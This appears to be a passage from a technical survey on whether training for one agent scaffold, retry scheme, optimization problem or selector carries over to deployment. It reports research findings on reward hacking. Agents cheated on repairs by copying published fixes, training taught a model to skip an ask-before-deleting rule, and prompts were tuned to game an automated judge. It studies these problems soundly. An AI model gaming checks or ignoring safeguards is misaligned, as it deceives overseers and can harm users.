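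KAT-Coder's training mixes a very simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with complex ones such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant). The simple scaffold gives a cleaner training signal, and the complex ones resemble real use. The team also renames tools and adds faults such as missing packages and cut-off output. However, it evaluated the finished model in Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so those benchmark scores don't test transfer to an unfamiliar scaffold.

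### Eighteen scaffolds out of 243

Five components with three versions each give $3^5 = 243$ possible scaffolds. Bai and colleagues chose 18 of them for training using an *orthogonal design*, a method from experimental statistics. For any two components, each of the nine pairs of versions appears equally often, so the number of scaffolds must be a multiple of nine. A standard lower bound for such designs requires at least $1 + 5 \times (3-1) = 11$ scaffolds, so 18 is the smallest size to try. In the resulting set, each pair appears twice and each version six times.

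They held out another 18 scaffolds for testing. Each was a new combination of component versions that had all appeared in training. They also tested on Claude Code, which was outside the constructed family.

Each training task had two scaffolds, one drawn at random and another as similar to the first as possible. The control model received the same amount of training, but only in the plain version of all five components. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with GRPO. ClawGym-Bench covers general computer tasks, PinchBench covers work such as research and scheduling, and JobBench-Easy covers harder professional tasks.

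| Benchmark | Test scaffold | Untrained | Trained in one | Trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym-Bench | 18 held out | 18.1 | 37.3 | 52.8 |
| ClawGym-Bench | Claude Code | 33.9 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| PinchBench | 18 held out | 32.7 | 45.6 | 56.2 |
| PinchBench | Claude Code | 32.7 | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| JobBench-Easy | 18 held out | 7.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| JobBench-Easy | Claude Code | 6.8 | 5.8 | 14.8 |

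On JobBench-Easy, single-scaffold training left the model slightly worse in Claude Code than it was before training. The 30B model's PinchBench score in Claude Code also fell, from 51.5 to 50.3. Both drops are about one point, so they could be noise. Bai and colleagues saw a larger drop when they trained the 30B model in OpenClaw alone. Its PinchBench score in Claude Code was 48.3, more than three points below the untrained model's.

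Single-scaffold training still raised the Claude Code score in ten of twelve comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two training algorithms and three benchmarks. For the 4B model, training on 18 scaffolds instead of one added an average of 9.2 points with GRPO but 3.0 with PPO, mostly because single-scaffold training worked better with PPO.

The choice of the single scaffold matters a great deal too. Bai and colleagues repeated the 4B experiment with three other scaffolds, which they picked to be as different as possible:

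| Training scaffold | Average on held-out scaffolds | Average in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version of everything | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Alternative 1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Alternative 2 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Alternative 3 | 35.2 | 32.7 |
| All 18 | 40.9 | 37.2 |

Training in the plain scaffold gave the worst results. In Claude Code, a model trained only in Alternative 1, which has renamed tools, decoys, heavy summarizing and compulsory planning with progress checks, scored within about a point of the model trained on the 18-scaffold mixture. One likely reason is that it had to learn to plan and to work from summaries, which it also needs to do in a complex commercial scaffold. A developer who can train in only one scaffold should probably not choose the plainest. The mixture had a clearer lead on the held-out scaffolds, which resemble its training scaffolds more closely than Claude Code does.

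Adding scaffolds helped only up to a point. On ClawGym-Bench in Claude Code, the 4B model scored 39.0 after training in one scaffold, 43.8 after three well-chosen ones and 45.4 after a balanced set of 18. A random set of 18 gave 42.8, less than the set of three. Training in all 243 scaffolds did worse than training in the balanced 18, even on the 18 test scaffolds, which were then part of the training set. Every run used 300 steps of 16 tasks, which allows about 270 tasks per scaffold with 18 scaffolds but only about 20 with 243.

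The model also scored higher when trained on the same task in two scaffolds (45.4) than when the task was repeated in the same scaffold (43.6). With four scaffolds per task, the score fell to 42.0.

### When one scaffold was enough to help

Yu and colleagues found more encouraging results for single-scaffold training. They trained a 30B Qwen3 model on everyday tasks such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The table gives single-attempt success on the ClawEval benchmark.

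| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, two scaffolds the model had never used. Training in all three added 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. But the model had then practised in both, so these larger gains mainly show the value of training in the scaffold the deployed system will use. The only sign that variety itself helped is the rise from 46.0% to 48.5% in ZeroClaw.

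In both studies, training a model inside a single scaffold usually helps it in other scaffolds, but less than it could. Such training sometimes had no effect or did slight harm in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but never in Yu and colleagues', and this difference needs explaining.

Differences in starting scores may partly explain the results. The untrained model solved only about 12% of tasks in OpenClaw and Codex, so almost any improvement in general skill would show, whereas the 30B model already scored 51.5 on PinchBench in Claude Code before training. But starting scores can't be the full explanation, because the 4B model's score on JobBench-Easy fell even though it started very low.

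The training methods also differed. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on successful runs by a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, before reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used only reinforcement learning in their main comparison. Good examples might teach a model habits that work in many scaffolds, while reinforcement learning alone may teach it whatever earns reward in the training scaffold. Neither study tests this directly.

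Results from Xiaomi lend the idea some support. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its LLM-Core team tested Qwen3.5-9B in seven scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and success ranged from 36.4% to 60.6%. After fine-tuning on data from the team's larger MiMo models, but before any reinforcement learning, the range narrowed to 58.5% to 65.3%. Imitation removed most of the sensitivity to the scaffold, though data from several scaffolds could have had the same effect. Bai and colleagues also found that imitating runs collected in OpenClaw transferred to Claude Code slightly better than reinforcement learning in OpenClaw, by an average of 1.7 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 30B model.

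### Small scaffolds that can be recombined

Xiaomi's team argues against using commercial scaffolds for reinforcement learning. These scaffolds contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward doesn't measure, so it is harder to tell which of the model's choices deserve credit. Their parts also depend on each other, so a developer can't easily change just one. The team instead built a minimal agent loop with separate modules for the system prompt, tools and context management, and recombined these into small training scaffolds.

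As training progressed, the average success rate on a difficult coding benchmark rose from about 50% to 66% in three scaffolds that the model had not trained in: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. The team repeated the method with the fine-tuned 9B model, using four small scaffolds for training. The average gains from reinforcement learning were:

| Benchmark | In the four training scaffolds | In the three unseen scaffolds |
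|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 7.4 points | 3.9 points |

Between half and nearly all of the improvement carried over. These comparisons have no control model trained in one scaffold and tested in the same seven, so they don't show how much of the transfer came from the variety of scaffolds in training. Bai and colleagues' experiments provide that control, but with smaller training runs.

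### Borrowing other scaffolds during training

A developer who cares about only one scaffold may still gain from using others during training. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses other scaffolds only for tasks that the model can't solve in its usual one. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when all of them fail. More attempts in the same scaffold may fail for the same reason.

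The method starts with DeepSeek's agent scaffold and 19 variants of it. Another model wrote the variants after diagnosing failures, aiming each at particular problems. One variant reminds the agent to read every page of a long list. The model being trained first makes eight attempts in the base scaffold. If all of them fail, several language models vote on which eight variants are most likely to help, and the model tries once in each. These new attempts replace the failed group. The aim is for the model to learn the behaviour well enough to repeat it without the variant.

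The table gives average success for Qwen3.5-4B, always tested in the base scaffold, on tasks involving apps (AppWorld), software repair (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Base scaffold only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Base scaffold, with new attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Half base scaffold, half Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
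| Base scaffold and four variants throughout | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Variants only after failure (Harness-S) | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. On AppWorld, Harness-S even used fewer training runs than the version that retried in the base scaffold (3,032 compared with 3,616).

The two fixed mixtures did worse than ordinary training on AppWorld and DBBench, which seems to conflict with the success of multi-scaffold training elsewhere. The reason may be that the mixtures split the eight attempts at a task between scaffolds, so an attempt can earn credit just because its scaffold made the task easier. Bai et al. and Xiaomi's team both keep each group of attempts in one scaffold. Harness-S also compares attempts across scaffolds, but only after a failure in the base scaffold, when the model would otherwise learn nothing from the task.

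The model kept some of what it learned from the variants. In one training task, a variant helped it recover a Venmo account by reading an emailed code, resetting the password and checking the login. Later, in the base scaffold, the trained model recovered an Amazon account the same way, while an ordinarily trained model requested the code but never changed the password.

Other benefits still depended on the scaffold after training. Choosing the most suitable scaffold variant for each AppWorld task added 13.5 points before training and 4.6 afterwards. On both AppWorld and SWE-Gym, the trained model also did worse in Claude Code and OpenClaw than in its base scaffold, though it still outperformed the other trained models there.

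### Fitting the scaffold to the model

Developers can also keep the model fixed and improve the scaffold. In *scaffold evolution*, an AI agent reads records of past runs, edits the prompts, tools or control logic, tests the result and repeats. This carries the opposite risk, that the scaffold overfits to the tasks or the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of their variants changed as the model learned, and some variants that helped at first later hindered it.

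Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether such scaffolds generalize. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that earlier work reported results on the same tasks it had used for the search and never compared the method with simply making more attempts. They ran both comparisons on 89 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, allowing each method five rounds or attempts. Without access to the tests that grade the tasks, the results were:

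| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% |
| Original scaffold, model picks the best of five attempts | 72.3% |
| Scaffold evolved across all tasks | 67.4% |
| Scaffold adapted separately to each task | 71.8% |

GPT-5.4's score fell the most with the evolved scaffold, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Access to the tests didn't change the conclusion, and the evolved scaffolds generalized poorly to new tasks. But on long games, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated revision in a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and by 11% on a second set of games.

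Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, agree that earlier methods overfit, but attribute this to the freedom those methods give the editing agent. Their method rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or test. It also asks the model where the scaffold hindered it, and keeps only the reported problems that the record of the run supports. With GPT-5.4, five rounds of editing raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66%. They report that the edited scaffold also helped on new tasks and with other models.

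The disagreement is mostly about whether strict rules can prevent overfitting, but the starting points may also matter. HarnessCompass began with a single shell command and a short prompt, which left plenty of obvious improvements to find. Wang and colleagues began with a scaffold in which GPT-5.4 already solved about three quarters of the tasks.

### Does safe behaviour carry over?

Even if a model's gains in task success carry over to a new scaffold, its safety may not. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Because the models' weights were fixed, these experiments don't show how training in one scaffold affects safety in another.

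The closest measure of safe behaviour in the training experiments is how well the model follows the scaffold's instructions and limits. Bai and colleagues found that models improved more at this when trained in many scaffolds than in one. Following these rules is part of safe behaviour, but the measure doesn't cover cases where the scaffold has no rule or the user asks for something harmful.

Xiaomi's team warns that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to disregard a commercial scaffold's rules when following them doesn't affect the reward. If a scaffold requires the agent to ask before deleting files, but the reward depends only on finishing the task, training would favour not asking, because asking takes time and adds no reward. Training in many scaffolds wouldn't help if none of them rewarded asking, and the habit of not asking might transfer as well as any useful skill.

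Safeguards in the training environment can also hide a model's tendency to cheat. Xiaomi's team found agents that "repaired" software by downloading a newer version and copying the published fix. The team blocked network access, removed later versions from the project history and had another agent search for remaining loopholes. It also gave confirmed cheating no reward and trained the model on examples of correcting such behaviour. The share of runs with detected cheating stayed below 2%. Withholding reward and training on corrections could change what the model tends to do, but blocking the network only removes the opportunity to cheat. To find out whether the model has learned not to cheat, a developer would have to test it in an unfamiliar scaffold where it can access the published fix.

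## What is lost when the search is removed or changed?

Language models trained for repeated attempts have mostly lost a few points of accuracy when they get only one. Predictors trained for a single optimization problem can lose much more. In one test on a grid of roads, regret rose from about 4% to 43% of the optimal cost when the trips ran in a different direction.

### A bound for small changes

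Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average reward of model $\pi$ under procedure $T$, and suppose training produces a model $\hat\pi$ whose average reward under $T$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model's. The deployed system uses a different procedure, $T'$. For each model, $T$ and $T'$ produce distributions of final answers. The *total variation distance* between these distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. Let $d$ be the largest such distance over all models under consideration.

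Switching procedures changes a model's average reward by at most $d$. If $\pi'$ is the best model for $T'$, then

$$J_{T'}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_T(\hat\pi) - d \;\ge\; J_T(\pi') - \varepsilon - d \;\ge\; J_{T'}(\pi') - \varepsilon - 2d.$$

The trained model therefore falls short of the best model for the new procedure by at most $\varepsilon + 2d$. The distance $d$ counts twice because the switch can lower the trained model's performance and raise the other model's, each by up to $d$.

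The bound is useful when the change is small. Suppose a system allows 60 checked attempts instead of 64, and returns its first correct answer, or its first answer if all fail. The distance is then the difference in success rates, which is at most 2.4 points however hard the problem is. The change therefore adds, by the bound, less than 5 points to the model's original gap.

Removing the search is a much larger change. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 64 checked attempts succeed 96% of the time. The distance is 0.91, so the bound on the shortfall is 1.82, even though no reward can exceed 1.

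Measured losses are far smaller. Mistral-7B lost about 2 points of pass@1 when trained for 64 attempts, and an agent lost about 12 points when moved from its training scaffold to unseen ones. The bound can't predict such losses because it doesn't account for how training changed the model.

### Why training for retries can hurt single attempts

For any single prompt, training for retries multiplies the pass@1 gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which changes its size but not its direction. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that pass@1 can still fall because all prompts share the same weights, so a step that helps with one prompt can hurt with another.

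Suppose a model with two weights is trained on two prompts. It solves the easy prompt 90% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. The gradient of the success rate is $(1, 0)$ for the easy prompt and $(-0.5, 0.2)$ for the hard one, so increasing the first weight raises the success rate on the easy prompt but lowers it on the hard one. Ordinary training follows the average of the two gradients, $(0.25, 0.1)$.

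For eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.0000008 for the easy prompt and 5.6 for the hard one. The easy prompt practically disappears from the average, which becomes $(-1.40, 0.56)$. The inner product of the two averages is

$$0.25 \times (-1.40) + 0.1 \times 0.56 \approx -0.29.$$

Because it is negative, a small step that raises average pass@8 lowers average pass@1. Moving the weights by 0.01 times the pass@8 gradient has roughly this effect:

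| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before | 90.0% | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| pass@1 after | 88.6% | 5.8% | 47.2% |
| pass@8 before | 100% | 33.7% | 66.8% |
| pass@8 after | 100% | 38.1% | 69.0% |

Barakat and colleagues call this *negative prompt interference*. They give each prompt $x$ an agreement score $a(x)$, the inner product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. In the example the scores are 0.25 for the easy prompt and −0.105 for the hard one. With $J_k$ for average pass@k, they show that

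$$\langle \nabla J_k, \nabla J_1 \rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\,\big].$$

Without the multipliers, the average agreement score can't be negative, because it is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. The multipliers give hard prompts more weight in the average. A conflict therefore requires some prompts that have negative scores and are hard enough to outweigh the rest.

A larger $k$ strengthens the shift. If the interfering prompts are all harder than the rest, the gradients always conflict once $k$ is large enough. In the example, two attempts are enough to cause the conflict. If the easier prompt had a success rate of 20% instead of 90%, with the same gradients, the conflict would begin at seven attempts. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that interfering prompts aren't always the harder ones. Their result also describes a single small step, and pass@1 could later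 recover because the success rates and gradients change during training.

### Measuring the conflict

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two distilled DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only the MATH problems that each model solved very often or very rarely. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. The 7B model had 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones, but the pass@k weights still lowered the average score from 0.03 to −0.27.

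These were stress tests that left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the gradients for the models' final hidden layer. The more realistic experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8. Each of five runs used 2,000 MATH problems, and the tests used 500 others. The last row gives the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the two gradients conflict.

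| Training step | 0 | 125 | 250 | 375 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70.1% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| pass@8 | 83.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Cosine | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. The gradients didn't conflict at the start, so measuring them once before training would have missed the problem.

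The timing fits the theory, but the experiment had no comparison run with ordinary training, so some of the drop could come from other effects of training a small, already specialized model on 2,000 problems. The experiment also covers only one model, one benchmark and one value of $k$.

Two easy problems can also interfere with each other. For a 1.5B coding model on HumanEval, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered negatively, and for Llama 3.1 8B on 60 other programming problems, 23.3% did. In each of the coding model's five worst pairs, the model usually solved both problems. Pass@k training gives such problems little weight, so these pairs contribute little to the conflict.

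Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weights, reducing them for prompts with negative scores, or removing the part of each step that lowers pass@1. They haven't tested these remedies in training. In the two-prompt example, the third remedy would leave average pass@1 unchanged, but the hard prompt would improve less than half as fast.

### Problems the model never solves

Training for retries can also fail to improve performance on the hard problems it emphasizes. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 long attempts. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model eventually found correct answers to a small share of them. Training for pass@k did no better, and larger values of $k$ lowered both the share of problems answered correctly at least once in eight attempts and the average reward for single attempts.

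One reason is that no weight helps with a problem when every attempt fails. Qu and colleagues add that pass@k training shrinks the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which slows learning from the rare successes. Their result is consistent with the large pass@k gains on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, because the models there sometimes found a solution early in training.

Ordinary training also suffers from interference. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easier problems with 256 hard ones, progress on the hard problems started faster but levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. In a smaller experiment, adding one unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on a single hard one. The model kept improving on problems where it already earned rewards, a pattern known as *ray interference*. Training for pass@k puts more emphasis on the hard problems instead,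 but the two kinds of problem still compete for the same weights.

Training can improve results with retries without lowering pass@1. In their own method, Qu and colleagues give the model the beginning of a human-written solution during part of its training and let it finish the problem. On recent competition problems without such hints, pass@1 rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to as much as 83%.

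### The value of a good first answer

Generating eight attempts takes about eight times as much compute as generating one. Running them in parallel saves time, but the system may still have to wait for the slowest attempt. Many requests also have no reliable verifier. A program can run tests on code, but it can't check most legal or medical advice that way. Barakat and colleagues therefore argue that even systems designed for retries often need a model whose first answer is good.

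In their training run, the effect of training for pass@8 on overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests. If a share $s$ of requests gets eight checked attempts and the rest get one, overall accuracy changes by $1.65s - 2.40(1-s)$ points, which is positive only if $s$ is above 59%. For Walder and Karkhanis's Gemma model on MATH, the same calculation with 16 attempts gives a threshold of 21%.

Retries improved accuracy far more than the special training did. Before any training, allowing the Qwen model eight checked attempts instead of one raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 83.8%. A developer who doesn't know how often retries will be available can get most of the benefit by adding a verifier, without the special training.

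### When the optimization problem changes

In decision-focused learning, the model usually stays the same while the optimization problem changes. Mandi and colleagues warn that existing methods tailor a model to one optimization task, whereas real tasks vary, as in package delivery, where the stops are different every day. They list testing a model on similar but different problems as an open research direction.

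Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) ran such tests in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. Their linear models learned to predict travel costs on a 5×5 grid for trips from the top left to the bottom right. In the new task, trips ran from the bottom left to the top right, so the vertical roads pointed the other way, but the costs were generated by the same process. The table gives regret as a percentage of the optimal cost. A higher degree means the true costs are less linear, so the model is more misspecified. PEAR is Lee and colleagues' own decision-focused method.

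| Degree | Two-stage, old trips | Two-stage, new trips | SPO+, old trips | SPO+, new trips | PEAR, old trips | PEAR, new trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 9.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 | 43.4 | 4.2 | 21.4 |

Two-stage training did equally well on the old and new trips, because squared error weights every road equally. It had the lowest regret on the new trips at every degree. At high degrees, SPO+ was much better than two-stage training on the old trips and much worse on the new ones. At degree 2, it was barely better on the old trips, yet its regret on the new ones was over 9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that such models memorize good paths instead of learning each road's cost.

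Their theory helps explain the losses. They prove that, for a smooth objective whose binding constraints don't change, the gradient of regret is the prediction error with some parts removed and the rest rescaled. The removed parts are errors that can't affect the decision under the current constraints. Training doesn't correct these errors, and they can affect the decision when the constraints change.

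The two delivery routes that take 1 and 1.5 hours show how. The prediction (3, 4) is far too high for both, but the solver still picks the faster route. If a third route opens that takes 2 hours, and the model predicts its time correctly, the solver picks that route and the van loses an hour. With the prediction (1.4, 1.2), which was worse before the third route opened, the van still loses only half an hour.

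PEAR computes the filtered error directly. For linear problems, it also puts back a small part of what the filter removes, which may be one reason it lost less than SPO+ on the new trips. MuZero's learned model had a related weakness, since it was less accurate for action sequences that the agent rarely chose.

Accuracy isn't always the safer choice. Lee and colleagues also trained models for a knapsack that could hold half the total weight of 100 items, then changed its capacity. These are the regrets at degree 8:

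| Capacity as a share of total weight | 30% | 50% (training) | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| SPO+ | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| PEAR | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Here the decision depends mainly on how the items rank, and a good ranking remains useful at other capacities. SPO+ lost its advantage only at 90% capacity, where the solver has to identify the few items to leave out. Those items hardly affected the choices in training.

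In a third test, the researchers trained models for stock portfolios without short selling, then allowed it. Two-stage training had the lowest regret after the change, though every method did badly.

An accurate predictor is also trained for a particular task. *3D-Learning* (2026) describes ordinary training as the special case of decision-focused learning in which the cost of a decision is the prediction error. Minimizing prediction error has an unusual advantage: perfect predictions give the best decision under any constraints, whereas a model with zero regret on one problem may not give the best decisions on others.

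### Costs that keep changing

If the true costs become known after each decision, the developer can keep updating the model. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) proves the first guarantees for this setting. In each round, the model predicts the costs from the features, the solver makes a decision, and then the true costs become known. Both the costs and the distribution of features may change from round to round.

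Regret here compares the learner with other choices of model parameters, rather than comparing one decision with the best decision. Let $f_t(\theta)$ be the expected cost in round $t$ of deciding with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta_t$ be the parameters the learner uses. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{static regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta), \qquad \text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_\theta f_t(\theta).$$

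Suppose roadworks reverse the ranking of two routes halfway through the year, and the features contain no sign of the change. Static regret compares the learner with the best single model for the whole year, while dynamic regret uses a harder benchmark that can switch models as soon as the roadworks begin.

Capitaine and colleagues propose one algorithm for static regret and another for dynamic regret. The first refits the model to all past rounds, with some random noise in the target. The second takes a gradient step based on the latest round only. Both smooth the solver's decision during training but use the ordinary solver for the real decisions.

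Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per round is at most

$$T^{-1/4} + \xi \;\;\text{(static)}, \qquad \left(\frac{1+P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4} + \xi \;\;\text{(dynamic)}.$$

$P_T$ is the total distance that the near-best parameters move over the $T$ rounds, and $\xi$ is the error of the routine that searches for them. If $\xi$ is negligible, halving the static bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The dynamic bound shrinks only if the near-best parameters move less per round on average as $T$ grows. If they keep moving at a steady rate, $P_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and more data doesn't help. The proofs also assume that near-ties between decisions are rare. In practice, the search would use gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee a small $\xi$.

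In simulations with 5,000 rounds, the learner had to pick the lowest-cost item from several using a badly misspecified linear model. Both algorithms had lower costs than online versions of two-stage training and SPO+, although their predictions were less accurate. The true parameters fluctuated randomly around a fixed centre, so the simulations provide little evidence of how the algorithms handle a lasting shift.

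The theory also assumes that the set of allowed decisions is fixed, so it covers roads that become slower but not a delivery company whose stops change every day. And it assumes the true costs are known after every round, whereas a chatbot's developer often never learns whether an answer was right.

### Perturbed inputs

A model can also make worse decisions when its input data change slightly, even if the optimizer stays the same. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline on knapsack, portfolio and *Warcraft* path problems. Each of the two attacks tested shifted every input feature by a small fixed amount, in the direction chosen to most increase either the prediction error or the regret.

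On the knapsack problems, models that started with low regret were the most robust to the attack on their predictions but the most vulnerable to the attack on their decisions. The reverse was true of models that started with high regret. All of these models predicted the item values poorly, even those that made good decisions.

On the portfolio and *Warcraft* problems, most models predicted the true values closely and were fairly robust to both attacks. The *Warcraft* model with the largest prediction error also degraded the most. Farhat concludes that a model is more vulnerable when it makes good decisions from predictions that are far from the truth.

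The evidence for this is a correlation across three tasks, which also differ in other ways. Each attack on regret used the approximate gradient of the method under attack, so a method may look robust because its gradient was of little use to the attacker. The two-stage model has no such gradient and faced only the attack on predictions. We therefore can't tell from these tests whether training for accuracy would have protected the decisions better.

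## Can training fit a model to its selector's mistakes?

Training can fit a model to its selector's mistakes because it makes an answer more likely whenever the selector scores it highly, whether or not the answer is good. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs, using scores from a learned reward model that never ran the code. The reward model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The reward for passing real tests rose to about 0.62, then fell to 0.06, by which time the model was writing useless answers of about 17 tokens.

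Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates three processes that can cause it.

Selection leaves the model unchanged. Best-of-N finds answers that the selector overrates more often as N grows, but only if the model already writes such answers sometimes.

*Adaptation to a fixed selector* changes the model, so repeated updates can make an error common even if it was once too rare for best-of-N to find. A developer can cause the same problem without changing any weights by repeatedly editing a prompt to get more outputs past an automated judge. In one system that Wahi describes, an edit that copied the judge's vocabulary raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23% to 80%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

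In *co-adaptation*, the selector changes too. A developer may repair it after each exploit, or train it together with the model.

In inference-aware training, the same reward model may both supply the training reward and pick the answer in the deployed system. Training then makes overrated answers more common, and selection favors them. Some errors don't have this effect. For example, a reward model that scores every answer 0.2 too high still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N picks the same answer it would with accurate scores.

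### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

In a hypothetical example, one in ten of a base policy's answers is worth 0.9, one in a thousand is worth 0, and the rest are worth 0.5. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the worthless ones, which it scores 1.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the pick | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
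| Average true value of the pick | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Chance that the pick is worthless | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 23% | 63% |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at around 36 samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same two opposing effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, the regret of best-of-N is at most

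$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Regret here is the gap in true reward between a good comparison policy and the answer that best-of-N returns. $C$ measures how rare that policy's answers are under the base policy. If the comparison policy gives only right answers and the base policy gives them 5% of the time, $C$ is 20. $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. As $N$ grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the second term grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is only about 0.03, since the reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of answers.

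With the best choice of $N$, regret is about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring $C$ and logarithms. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N can't do better at any $N$. Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, reduces regret to about $\varepsilon$, the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can reach, up to constants. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, regret falls from about 0.01 to about 0.001.

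The method draws an answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below $\lambda$ never come out. Above it, the probability grows in proportion to the score, so a single top-scoring answer can't take over. In the example, $\beta = 0.01$ gives an average true value of 0.88. That is slightly above the best that best-of-N achieves, and it doesn't fall however many answers the system samples. But $\beta$ needs tuning: 0.1 gives 0.68 and 0.001 gives 0.80. The exponential formula that solves ordinary KL-penalized training has no such guarantee, whatever the value of $\beta$.

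In the experiments, the pessimistic method beat best-of-N mainly when the reward model was weak. On school mathematics problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods across tasks were within the margin of error, even though Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each task. They think this is because the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal on such tasks.

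A better selector also helps. Reddy M and Karmakar had language models judge programs without running them, then compared each judge's pick with the best program available. When the number of candidates rose from two to 32, the share of the achievable reward earned by Claude Haiku 4.5's picks fell from 84% to 73%. The share for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

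The guarantee for inference-time pessimism depends on the reward model's error on answers from a fixed base policy. Training changes the policy, so a reward model that was accurate on the old answers may be inaccurate on the new ones.

### Where pass@k training pushes hardest

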